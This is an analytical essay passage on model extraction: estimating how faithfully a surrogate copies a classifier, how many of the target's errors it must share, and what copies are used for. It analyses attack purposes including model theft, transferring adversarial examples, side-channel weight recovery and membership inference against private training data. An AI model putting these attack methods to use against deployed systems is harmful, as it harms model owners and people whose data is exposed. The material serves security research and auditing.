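How much queries from outside the target's domain help a copier depends on the target. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a straight boundary in a plane, *y* = *αx*, where only inputs with *x* between 20 and 80 matter for the task. If the same line continues outside that range, two points anywhere on the boundary are enough to find *α*. If the owner adds an unrelated line at each end, the whole boundary has five parameters and takes at least six points to find. With two unrelated lines at each end, it has nine parameters and takes at least ten points. The boundary between 20 and 80 is the same in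 each case, but a copier who doesn't know that range has to map the whole boundary.

They then tested this on real models, including a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The copier could make as many queries as there were images in the target's training set. It had some of those images and filled the remaining queries with images from elsewhere, such as photographs of house numbers. Adding these outside images improved the surrogate's accuracy by up to 50% when the copier had 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% when it had half of them.

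Next, the researchers altered the target to make its answers to outside queries useless. When the target's confidence in an answer was low, which they took as a sign that the input was from outside the domain, it returned an invented label instead, chosen so that similar inputs got similar labels. The outside queries then helped much less, and surrogates trained with them were often no better than those trained without them. The effect was weaker for some queries to a language classifier, because those queries resembled its real data.

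Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy and explicitly left fidelity out of their study, but limits on fidelity can be calculated from their figures. With half of the training images and no outside queries, the surrogate was right on 92.09% of test images and the target on 95.54%. Both must have been right on at least 87.63% of the images, so fidelity was at least that high. It was at most 96.55%, because the difference in accuracy means the models disagreed on at least 3.45% of the images.

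The conclusion about outside queries also depends on the reference distribution. If the copier only cares about photographs, the invented labels are a nuisance. If the reference distribution is uniform, or the copier wants a digital twin of the service, the copy must reproduce those labels too, and the copier can learn them only from outside queries.

### Estimating fidelity from a sample

To estimate fidelity, an evaluator draws *n* inputs from the reference distribution, sends them to the original model and the copy, and reports the share of matching answers. If the true fidelity is *F*, the standard error of this estimate is √(*F*(1 − *F*)/*n*). With 10,000 inputs and an observed fidelity of 98%, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 97.7% to 98.3%.

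That formula is uninformative when there are no disagreements, because it gives an error of zero. Instead, one can calculate the highest true disagreement rate *p* that is still plausible given the result. The chance of *n* matches in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If 10,000 test inputs produce no disagreements, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is therefore about 0.03% at 95% confidence. On a service that answers a million queries a day, that rate would mean about 300 different answers daily. For Khouna and colleagues' 3,000 uniform inputs, the limit is 0.1%.

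A tester would have to compare two models on 3 million sampled inputs, and find no mismatch, to show that they disagree on at most one input in a million. Each input requires an additional query to the target. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, those queries would cost $1,500, whereas extracting a simple model cost less than ten cents.

Sampling error also matters when comparing methods. Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023), in *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*, trained targets on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and surrogates on the other half, labelled by the target. They measured the surrogates' fidelity on 5,000 images, half of the test set. For their largest target, a single network reached 93.72%, and a combination of six networks with different designs reached 94.09%. The difference is fewer than 20 images, and each figure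 has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Both surrogates were tested on the same images, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than those margins suggest, but I wouldn't put much weight on this one result.

The stronger evidence is that combinations of networks did at least slightly better than single ones for nearly every target Pape and colleagues tried. The gain was 1.78 points for the smallest CIFAR-10 target, and they call the improvements marginal.

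All these calculations assume that the test inputs are independent draws from the reference distribution and that the copier hasn't used them for anything else. A thousand frames from one video give a much less precise estimate than a thousand separate photographs. Using the test inputs to choose between surrogates inflates the measured fidelity. If a copier trains 20 surrogates that each have a true fidelity of 98%, tests them on the same 1,000 inputs and keeps the best, its score will typically be about 98.8% if their mismatches are largely unrelated. Testing it on a second, unused sample would give an estimate of about 98%.

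## Why a faithful copy has the target's errors, and how many of them

If a surrogate always gives the same answer as its target, it has to be wrong wherever the target is wrong. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. On a share *e* of the reference distribution, the target's top label is not the true label.
2. On an input drawn from that distribution, the surrogate gives the target's top label with probability 1.
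3. Therefore the surrogate is wrong on the same inputs, with the same wrong labels, and its error rate is also *e*.

If the surrogate gave the true label, or a different wrong one, on some of the inputs that the target gets wrong, the two models would disagree on those inputs. If those inputs had any chance of coming up, the models would match with a probability below 1, which contradicts premise 2.

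The argument holds however the copier built the surrogate, and whether or not they know any true labels. It also means that a perfect copy can't improve on its target. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) make this point about distillation. Some of their student models were more accurate than teachers of the same design, which was possible only because the students had failed to match their teachers' predictions.

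Jagielski and colleagues write that a high-fidelity extraction "should replicate the errors of the victim". "Should" can express a logical consequence, as in the argument above, since a perfectly faithful copy necessarily has the target's errors. It can also describe a test of fidelity, in which the tester collects inputs that the target gets wrong and checks whether the surrogate gives the same wrong answers.

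If a surrogate lacks even one of the target's errors, its fidelity isn't perfect, but it can have all of them and still disagree with the target on other inputs. In the threshold example, the target wrongly answers 0 for inputs between 0.50 and 0.60. A surrogate that always answers 0 has all of the target's errors, yet its fidelity on uniform inputs is only 60%, so a tester also has to include inputs that the target gets right.

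A shared error is usually better evidence of fidelity than a shared right answer, because two good classifiers give the same right answers anyway. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) make a similar point about comparing image classifiers with people, and call the few errors the most informative trials. They add that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient to conclude that two systems work the same way. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, sort a list by different procedures but always return the same result. Such a difference doesn't matter for a digital twin, because the definition concerns only outputs.

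### How many errors an imperfect copy must share

Real surrogates made by training have a fidelity *F* below 1. The number of errors they share with the target then depends on where the disagreements fall. Let *q* be the inheritance rate, the share of the target's errors on which the surrogate gives the same wrong answer, and let *s* be the share of the target's errors that the surrogate corrects. With more than two classes, *q* and *s* can add up to less than 1, because the surrogate may give a different wrong answer. Finally, let *d* be the share of all inputs that the target gets right and the surrogate gets wrong. Every input then belongs to one row of this table:

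| Target | Surrogate | Share of inputs | Same label? | Surrogate right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 1 − *e* − *d* | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | *d* | No | No |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | *eq* | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Right | *es* | No | Yes |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | *e*(1 − *q* − *s*) | No | No |

The three rows without a matching label add up to the total disagreement, so 1 − *F* = *d* + *e*(1 − *q*). Since *d* can't be negative, *e*(1 − *q*) is at most 1 − *F*, and rearranging gives

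*q* ≥ 1 − (1 − *F*)/*e*

In words, the surrogate can avoid the target's errors only by disagreeing with it, and it has only 1 − *F* of disagreement to spend. The lowest possible inheritance rates are:

| Fidelity | Target wrong on 20% | Target wrong on 10% | Target wrong on 5% | Target wrong on 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.5% | 97.5% | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
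| 98% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 95% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros appear wherever the disagreement is at least as large as the target's error rate. For example, a perfect classifier agrees with a 90%-accurate target on exactly the 90% of inputs that the target gets right, so it has 90% fidelity but none of the target's errors. It could have been built without querying the target. If the target is 99.5% accurate, a perfect classifier has 99.5% fidelity and still has none of the target's errors. The more accurate the target, the higher the fidelity must be to guarantee any shared errors.

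When the target makes many errors, high agreement can guarantee that the copy shares most of them. Stanton and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network, on only 200 pictures of handwritten digits, and its test accuracy was 84 to 86%. They then used this network as a teacher, training a student of the same design on its answers to as many as 758,000 pictures. With enough of these, teacher and student agreed on over 99% of test pictures. The teacher was wrong on at least 14% of them, so the student must have inherited at least 1 − 0.01/0.14, or about 93%, of its errors. They didn't report this rate, but it follows from their figures. The student saw several thousand times as many pictures as the teacher had trained on, but any gain in accuracy was within the normal variation between runs.

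A high fidelity score doesn't set a useful upper limit on *q*. Surrogates B and C in the threshold example both have 98% fidelity on uniform inputs, so the bound guarantees that each inherits at least 80% of the target's errors. C, which switches at 0.58, inherits exactly 80%. B, which switches at 0.62, inherits all of the errors because it disagrees with the target only on inputs that the target gets right.

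Fidelity also limits how far the two models' accuracies can differ. The surrogate gains *es* by correcting errors and loses *d* by making new ones, so its accuracy minus the target's is *es* − *d*. Each of these quantities is part of the disagreement, so neither can exceed 1 − *F*, and nor can the difference between them:

|surrogate accuracy − target accuracy| ≤ 1 − *F*

With a 90%-accurate target and 98% fidelity, the surrogate's accuracy must be between 88% and 92%. B is at the bottom of this range because it only adds errors, and C is at the top because it only corrects the target's errors.

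Stanton and colleagues observed something like this narrowing when they trained students on the answers of a teacher of the same design, using CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and extra pictures from an image generator. With few extra pictures, the students were more accurate than the teacher. As the researchers added more, the students agreed with the teacher more often, and their accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

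A closer but still imperfect copy can be more or less accurate than a looser one, depending on whether it loses more new errors (inputs only the copy gets wrong) or more corrections (inputs only the target gets wrong). So it is not very surprising that *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how well student language models perform and how closely they agree with their teachers.

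### Working out the inheritance rate from accuracy and fidelity

Papers on extraction often report a surrogate's accuracy and fidelity but not how many errors it inherited. These two figures, together with the target's accuracy, are enough to narrow the inheritance rate down. In the table of cases, fidelity is (1 − *e* − *d*) + *eq*, and the surrogate's accuracy is (1 − *e* − *d*) + *es*. Both include the inputs that both models get right, which cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

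*F* − surrogate accuracy = *e*(*q* − *s*)

If fidelity is higher than accuracy, the surrogate inherits more of the target's errors than it corrects. If it is lower, the surrogate corrects more than it inherits. The identity is exact, as the surrogates in the threshold example confirm (the inputs are uniform and *e* is 10%):

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Accuracy | *q* | *s* | *F* − accuracy | *e*(*q* − *s*) |
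| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% | −10 points | −10 points |
| B | 98% | 88% | 100% | 0% | 10 points | 10 points |
| C | 98% | 92% | 80% | 20% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Always answers 0 | 60% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 10 points | 10 points |

With two classes, each input has only one wrong answer, so *s* = 1 − *q* and the identity gives the exact inheritance rate, *q* = ½(1 + (*F* − surrogate accuracy)/*e*). For C this is ½(1 + 0.06/0.10), or 80%. With more classes, the identity gives a range. The inheritance rate is lowest if the surrogate corrects none of the target's errors and gives a different wrong label wherever it doesn't inherit one. It is highest if the surrogate corrects every error it doesn't inherit.

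Jagielski and colleagues give the figures needed for CIFAR-10. Their target was right on 95.75% of the 10,000 test images, so *e* is 4.25%. With 4,000 queries and the method that also learns from unlabelled images, their surrogate reached 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity. The difference is 0.70 percentage points, so *q* − *s* is 0.70/4.25, or about 0.16. The inheritance rate is therefore at least 16% (if *s* is 0) and at most 58% (if *q* and *s* add to 1).

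The target misclassified 425 images and the surrogate misclassified 671. The surrogate inherited between 70 and about 247 of the target's errors, so at least 424 of its errors, or 63%, weren't copies. It had at most about 58% of the target's errors, even though its fidelity was 94%. The general bound doesn't help here, because the disagreement of 6.01% is larger than the target's error rate.

Jagielski and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it is only approximate. They ran each experiment five times and took the median over the last 20 saved versions of the surrogate in each run. The identity holds for any single surrogate and for averages over several, but not exactly for medians. If the difference between fidelity and accuracy were really 0.60 or 0.80 points, the range for *q* would be 14–57% or 19–59%, respectively, so a small discrepancy wouldn't change the conclusion much.

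The same calculation for SVHN, the house-number data, gives a similar result. The target's accuracy was 97.36%, and after 4,000 queries the surrogate had 97.07% accuracy and 97.61% fidelity. The surrogate therefore reproduced between 20% and 60% of the target's errors. Although its fidelity was higher than the target's accuracy, it may have missed most of those errors.

It is also possible to check whether further queries made the CIFAR-10 surrogate better at reproducing errors:

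| Queries | Accuracy | Fidelity | Difference | Range for *q* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 87.98% | 88.79% | 0.81 points | 19–60% |
| 1,000 | 90.63% | 91.39% | 0.76 points | 18–59% |
| 4,000 | 93.29% | 93.99% | 0.70 points | 16–58% |

As the number of queries increased from 250 to 4,000, fidelity rose by 5.2 points and accuracy by 5.3. The surrogate agreed with the target more often because it was right more often, with no sign that it inherited more errors on balance. The ranges are wide enough that *q* might have risen, but then *s* must have risen by at least as much. The reasons lie in how such surrogates learn, which a later section covers.

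It would be better to measure *q* directly. A tester who has the true labels can find the test inputs the target gets wrong and count how often the surrogate gives the same wrong answer. This estimate is less precise than the one for fidelity, because it uses only the target's errors. With 425 errors and a *q* near 50%, the 95% margin is about 5 points either way, whereas the margin on fidelity from all 10,000 images is about half a point. The margin on *q* also widens as the target gets better, since there are fewer errors to test.

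### Agreement that would occur anyway

Some of the agreement between two models comes from accuracy alone. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. The 75% model must therefore have higher fidelity to the 95% model than the 55% model does, even though none of them was trained to copy another.

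Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call error consistency. It starts from the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, *c*_obs. It then compares this with the share to expect if the models' errors were independent. For models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected share is

*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of inputs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% in total. Error consistency is the excess over this figure, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

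κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp)

A κ of 1 means that the two models are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. A κ of 0 means that they agree only as often as they would if their errors were independent, and a negative κ means that they agree less often than that.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ in a way that fits extraction well. Suppose one classifier copies another's response with some probability and otherwise responds independently, with the same accuracy. They proved that κ then equals the probability of copying. For example, suppose a surrogate copies only half the answers of a two-class target with 90% accuracy. Then κ is 0.5, but fidelity is as high as 91%, because the two models would agree 82% of the time even without copying. The surrogate inherits 55% of the target's errors, 50% by copying and a tenth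 of the other 50% by chance.

That interpretation only works directly if the two accuracies are equal. Surrogate A in the threshold example has a κ of 0 because κ is always 0 when exactly one model is perfect. If both are perfect, κ is undefined because its denominator is zero. B has a κ of 0.90 and C has 0.88, although B inherits all of the target's errors and C inherits 80%. B's extra errors lower its κ, so κ can't substitute for the inheritance rate.

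κ is also a noisy measure when the sample is small. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval still covered about 0.2 with 400 trials. The problem is worst for models that are nearly always right, which are also the models that people are most likely to want to copy.

A more serious problem for extraction is that error consistency ignores which wrong answer each model gives. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, two models that are always wrong but give different wrong answers count as perfectly consistent. With the CIFAR-10 figures, a surrogate that inherits fewer of the target's errors can therefore get a higher score. If it inherited only 16% of them and gave different wrong answers on the rest, κ would be 0.76. If it inherited 58% and corrected the rest, κ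 would be 0.42.

Goel and colleagues propose a measure called CAPA, which counts different wrong answers as disagreement and can use the models' probabilities. When only labels are available, the observed agreement is the fidelity. For questions with *K* options, the expected agreement becomes *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*K* − 1), assuming each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would then agree on 81.3% of four-option questions. With ten options, the CIFAR-10 surrogate scores about 0.44 whether it inherited 16% of the errors or 58%. This is better than giving the less faithful copy a higher score, but it still doesn't determine *q*.

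These corrections use independent errors only as a baseline. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of many language models and found that unrelated models often make the same mistakes. Two models can therefore share more errors than chance predicts even if neither was copied from the other.

Stanton and colleagues address this with a control experiment. They train one student on the teacher's answers and a second student, by the same procedure, on the answers of an independently trained teacher. They measure how often each student agrees with the original teacher. If both students agree with it equally often, the first student's fidelity comes from generally good performance, not from its particular teacher. An evaluator could do the same with *q*. If the copy has 50% of the target's errors and the control has 45%, training on the target's answers accounts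 for only about 5 of those 50 percentage points.

### Other inputs, looser matches and changed labels

The argument that a faithful copy has the target's errors only covers errors on the reference distribution. If no inputs fall between 0.40 and 0.70 in the threshold example, surrogate A has 100% fidelity, but the target makes no errors on the remaining inputs for A to copy. If inputs between 0.50 and 0.60 arrive later, the target gets them all wrong and A gets them all right. A functionally equivalent copy would get them wrong too, because it matches the target on every possible input.

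When fidelity is imperfect, the inheritance rate can also change with the distribution. C inherits 80% of the target's errors on uniform inputs between 0 and 1. On inputs between 0.55 and 0.65, it inherits only 60%, because this range includes all the errors that C corrects (0.58 to 0.60) but excludes many that it inherits (0.50 to 0.55). The bound still holds if *e* and *F* are both measured on the narrower range. The target is wrong on 50% of those inputs and fidelity is 80%, so the bound is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 60%. Combining an error rate from one test set with a fidelity from another can give a false result.

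The argument also requires a similarity function that counts two answers as matching only if they have the same top label. Suppose instead that two answers match whenever the models have the same two highest-scoring classes, in either order. For a harmless mole, the target might rank melanoma first and harmless mole second, while the surrogate ranks them the other way round. The answers would match even though the surrogate doesn't have the target's error.

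Jagielski and colleagues used a looser measure, top-five fidelity, for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their best surrogate scored 96.24%, and the target's top label was wrong on 15.8% of images. A top-five match doesn't mean that the top labels agree, so these figures can't be put into the bound to conclude that the surrogate inherited at least 76% of the target's errors.

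When a model returns a number and the surrogate matches it only to within a tolerance, a weaker version of the argument holds. If the surrogate's house valuations are always within $5,000 of the target's, and the target overvalues a house by $20,000, the surrogate overvalues it by between $15,000 and $25,000. The surrogate reproduces every large error approximately, but errors smaller than the tolerance may disappear or change direction.

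Fidelity compares two models with each other and doesn't involve the true labels, so *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* notes that it can be high even when the target is inaccurate. Accuracy, *e*, *q* and *s* all depend on the true labels. Suppose experts revise the true threshold in the running example to 0.60. The target now has no errors to inherit, and Surrogate A, which was perfect, is now wrong on the 10% of inputs where it used to correct the target. Its fidelity stays at 90%.

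The argument for perfect copies still holds under any such change, because two models that give the same label on every input are wrong on the same inputs, whatever the true labels are.

For imperfect copies, mistakes in the test labels affect the calculated inheritance rate. If 25 of the target's 425 recorded errors on CIFAR-10 were correct answers on mislabelled images, a surrogate that gave the same answers on those images would have inherited 25 correct answers. Correcting the labels would change both models' accuracies and the range for *q*, but fidelity would still be 93.99%.

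## Which purposes need the target's errors

### Theft and reconnaissance

Whether a copier should want the target's errors depends on what the copy is for. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives. In theft, the copier wants a working model without the expense of designing and training one. In reconnaissance, the copier studies the copy to attack the target, for instance by finding inputs the target will get wrong.

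A thief has no use for the target's errors. If the copy answers "harmless mole" where the target wrongly answers "melanoma", the thief has a better product. In the picture of crosses and dots, Jagielski and Papernot say that a thief would prefer the line that separates all the points correctly, and someone doing reconnaissance would prefer the line that repeats the target's four mistakes. Wherever the copy corrects an error, it gives false information about the target. Inherited errors can even hurt a thief, because an owner may offer them as evidence of copying, which a later section covers.

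For theft, the reference distribution is the inputs that the thief's customers will send. The thief should compare the copy's accuracy with that of a model they could have trained without the target. Jagielski and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet. Their target had been trained on a billion Instagram images and was right 84.2% of the time. Their simulated thief had 1.3 million unlabelled pictures and queried the target on a tenth of them. The best copy was right on 64.5% of test images, compared with 62.5% for a model trained the same way on the dataset's own labels. Using the target's answers therefore raised accuracy by two percentage points, but left the copy almost 20 points behind the target.

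One copy can serve both theft and reconnaissance. In *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Shen, He and colleagues (2021) copied models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. One of their copies had an accuracy of 87.7% and a fidelity of 90.6%, so the errors it inherited from the target outnumbered those it corrected by 2.9% of all inputs. This difference makes the copy slightly less useful to a thief but slightly more useful for reconnaissance. RAND's *Model Extraction* likewise lists both imitation products and "training ranges", where attackers look for weaknesses before attacking the original.

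### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that a model gets wrong) are easier to find with the model's weights, and a copier has the copy's weights but not the target's. Searching on the copy also avoids queries to the target that its owner might notice, as Shen and colleagues point out. An example found on the copy transfers if it also fools the target.

Jagielski and colleagues achieved a transfer rate of 100% with copies of small networks (50,000 to 400,000 parameters) whose weights they had recovered directly, as a later section explains. They altered images with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard method that improves an alteration in small steps. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, no pixel could change by more than 0.1 in a handwritten digit or 0.03 in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The copy of the largest digit network had a fidelity of 99.31%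 on test images, so a transfer rate of 100% doesn't require perfect fidelity. But they reported no comparison with an independently trained network, so the result doesn't show how much of the transfer was due to copying.

Adversarial examples also transfer between models even when neither is a copy of the other. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who prepare their examples on another model without querying the target. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers an explanation. Training data contains patterns that help predict the label but that a slight alteration can disrupt. Two models trained on separate samples of the same kind of data tend to rely on the same brittle patterns, so an alteration that exploits those patterns fools both. If this is right, an attacker with similar training data can often fool the target without copying it.

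However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that adversarial examples hardly transfer between models trained in fundamentally different ways, such as one that learns from labels and one that learns which pictures are versions of the same original. An independently trained model is therefore a good stand-in for the target only if its training closely resembled the target's.

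Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, compared copies of a target with an independently trained model. They simulated an attacker who measures a device's power consumption while it runs the target, instead of querying the target. The target classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 84.45% accuracy. The researchers prepared adversarial examples on an exact replica of the target, on approximate copies recovered from the simulated measurements, and on a model trained independently on CIFAR-10. They changed no pixel by more than 5/255. With 5,000 measurements, examples from the approximate copies worked about as well as those from the exact replica, and better than those from the independently trained model. Many of the copies' weights were still slightly wrong, since even 150,000 measurements were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

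Qaiss and colleagues also made partial copies. They kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest until the model's accuracy was within 1.1 percentage points of the target's. The more layers they had recovered, the better the examples transferred, though all the models were about equally accurate. This is good evidence that resembling the target helps in addition to accuracy, although the researchers measured accuracy and recovered weights, not fidelity. The copies came from an idealised simulation without noise. With realistic noise, recovery failed at the first layer, so the experiment shows how such copies could be used, but not that an attacker could make them this way.

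Transfer rates from different papers are hard to compare. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* lists the settings of twelve papers that report them, and the largest permitted change to a pixel ranges from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger changes transfer more easily, which, according to the review, may affect the score more than the copying method does. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adds that, under a permissive test, the choice of surrogate alone can produce a high transfer rate. The paper therefore also uses stricter tests, in which an example must produce one particular wrong label. These come closer to testing fidelity because both models must give the same wrong answer.

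### Which errors an attacker needs

The threshold example from earlier sections shows what an attacker needs from a copy. The true label changes from 0 to 1 at 0.50, but the target switches at 0.60. Suppose an attacker starts from the input 0.65, which the target and all three surrogates correctly label 1, and lowers it until the surrogate's answer changes to 0:

| Surrogate | Switches at | Target's errors inherited | Altered input | Target's answer | Transfers? |
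| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0% | None (the true label changes too) | – | – |
| B | 0.62 | 100% | Just below 0.62 | 1 (right) | No |
| C | 0.58 | 80% | Just below 0.58 | 0 (wrong) | Yes |

C is more useful to the attacker than B, even though they have the same fidelity on uniform inputs and B has more of the target's errors. All of C's errors are also errors of the target, but B makes errors between 0.60 and 0.62 that the target doesn't. The share of the copy's errors that the target also makes matters more to an attacker than the inheritance rate, because a few such errors are enough. A still has none of them. The example also shows why larger alterations transfer more easily. If the attacker lowers the input to slightly more than 0.02 below B's threshold, the target gets it wrong as well.

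Errors on unaltered inputs hardly matter here. *Shared Vulnerabilities* excludes them by starting each test from 500 inputs that every surrogate and every target answers correctly. Fidelity on altered inputs does matter, and it can be much lower than on natural data. Jagielski and colleagues' surrogates of the clothing classifier agreed with it on about 93% of test images, but on only 65 to 74% of images altered to fool it.

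### Membership inference

Membership inference (working out whether a record was in a model's training data) can expose private facts. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

Models are usually more confident about records from their training data than about similar unseen records. Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for training records and 0.85 for others. A copy that gives 0.90 in both cases has perfect label fidelity because its top labels are the same, but it doesn't reproduce the difference in confidence. The copier therefore needs a similarity function that compares probabilities.

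The target's errors also help with membership inference, though sometimes only slightly. Suppose the target is right on all of its training records and on 90% of other records, and the copier guesses that a record is a member whenever the target gets it right. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the copier correctly classifies all the members and 10% of the non-members, for an overall accuracy of 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing. If the copier relied on a copy that corrected all of those errors, its accuracy would fall back to 50%.

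Karmakar and Basu, in *Marich* (NeurIPS 2023), tested whether membership inference works on copies made from labels alone. Their simulated copier took queries from public data that differed from the target's training data. In each round, the method first selected inputs on which the copy was least certain, then kept a varied subset of them, and finally chose those closest to earlier queries on which the copy matched the target worst. The copier sent these to the target and trained the copy further on the answers. In the cases the researchers plotted, the resulting copies' probabilities were two to four times closer to the target's than those of copies made with other ways of choosing queries. (They measured this with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.)

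They then ran membership inference on both the targets and the copies:

| Target and its training data | Queries | Source of non-members | Correct guesses using the target | Correct guesses using the copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 1,863 handwritten letters | Handwritten letters | 87.99% | 84.47% |
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 959 CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.02% | 96.32% |
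| Small image network, handwritten digits | 6,317 handwritten letters | Handwritten letters | 89.97% | 90.62% |
| Larger image network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 8,429 ImageNet photographs | Handwritten letters | 93.61% | 90.40% |
| BERT (a language model), BBC news | 1,070 articles from another news collection | The same other collection | 98.61% | 94.42% |

The copies did nearly as well as the targets, and in one case slightly better. But the members and the non-members always came from different datasets, which makes the test much too easy. In the fourth row, one can get a high score just by telling photographs from handwritten letters. The copy in that row was right on only 56.11% of test photographs, yet membership guesses based on it were correct 90.40% of the time. A convincing test would take the non-members from the same source as the members, for example CIFAR-10 photographs that the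 developer left out of training.

The reported agreement between guesses made with the target and with the copy is also hard to interpret. For BERT it was 91.02%, but if the guesses were right 98.61% and 94.42% of the time on the same records, both would be right on at least 93.03% of them, and agreement would be at least that high. Karmakar and Basu may have measured the figures on different records. Their results show that a copy can preserve the target's different responses to familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, but they don't establish that the copy can be used to tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

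Jagielski and colleagues mention another privacy-related use of a copy, inspecting its hidden layers for information the target was never meant to learn. For example, a model trained to estimate age from photographs might also encode ethnicity. They say functionally equivalent extraction makes this possible. But models with identical outputs can have different hidden layers. If reordering and rescaling the hidden units are the only ways to change a network's weights without changing its outputs, a functionally equivalent copy with the same architecture will have essentially the same hidden layers. Otherwise, the copier may find something that is true only of the copy.

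### Auditing a closed model

A regulator or researcher with no hostile intent may copy a lender's model to check whether it treats some applicants unfairly, because the lender won't share the original. For this audit, the copy, or surrogate, must reproduce the model's errors. If the model wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants from one group and the surrogate approves them, the auditor will miss the unfair treatment.

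An auditor needs to know the fidelity on the people the model makes decisions about, measured separately for each group. Within a group, the surrogate's refusal rate can't differ from the target's by more than the share of people on whom the two models disagree. If fidelity is 98% in each of two groups, each refusal rate may be off by up to 2 percentage points, and the gap between the groups by up to 4. An auditor who finds a 3-point gap in the surrogate therefore can't conclude that the target has any gap. The uncertainty is greater if the auditor knows only the overall fidelity, because a small group may contain most of the disagreements.

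An auditor who can query the target should measure refusal rates on the target's answers rather than a surrogate's. A surrogate is more useful for tasks that would take too many queries, such as searching for applicants whose outcome changes when a single detail of their application does. Checking each case against the target then removes false alarms, but it doesn't find the target's errors that the surrogate has corrected. An attacker can ignore those missed errors because one real error may be enough, but an auditor who wants to declare a model fair can't ignore them.

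### Explaining a model with a simpler one

The word "fidelity" has an older use in research on explaining models. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a method that queries a neural network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. People can follow the tree much more easily than the network's arithmetic. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the share of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same label. A tree that corrects the network's errors describes the network less accurately, even though it may be a better classifier.

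Rudin objected to such explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation model that doesn't always agree with the original is wrong about it on some inputs, and one that always agrees could replace it. Rudin concluded that developers should use models that people can understand in the first place.

The bound on inherited errors strengthens the first half of this objection. If a model is right on 90% of inputs and the tree agrees with it on 90%, the tree may have none of the model's errors. Someone whom the model wrongly refused a loan might then receive an explanation based on a tree that would have approved the loan. The model's owner can avoid this by running both models and withholding the explanation when their answers differ. But both models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons, for example if the tree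 does so because of low income and the model because of postcode.

I think Rudin's argument is strong when the owner can choose the model. It is less useful to an outside auditor, who has to examine whatever model the owner has deployed.

### Replacing a model without changing its behaviour

A company may want to replace a deployed model with a cheaper one without disturbing the systems that depend on it. The replacement should keep the old model's errors if something else compensates for them. Suppose a model overvalues every house by $20,000, and a lender's software subtracts $20,000 from each valuation. A new model that values houses correctly would make the lender's final figures $20,000 too low. If nothing compensates for an error, the company will usually prefer a replacement without it.

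The similarity function should compare the outputs that other systems use. Suppose a bank's staff review every payment with a fraud score above 0.8. A replacement could give every payment the same top label as the old model and still send twice as many to the staff, because it gives some of them higher scores. The reference distribution is the inputs the system will receive after the change. Recent traffic is a reasonable substitute, but it may contain few rare cases, such as payments made during a bank holiday.

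### The purposes compared

| Purpose | Reference distribution | Similarity function | Need for the target's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft | Inputs from the thief's customers | None (compare with the true labels) | Irrelevant, and harmful to accuracy |
| Finding adversarial examples | Slightly altered inputs | Same label | A few shared errors on altered inputs are necessary, and more are helpful |
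| Membership inference | Natural data, including outliers | Distance between probabilities | Helpful, but matching confidence matters more |
| Inspecting hidden layers | Every possible input | Same output | Not needed for their own sake, but a functionally equivalent copy has them all |
| Auditing | People the model makes decisions about, group by group | Same decision | Necessary |
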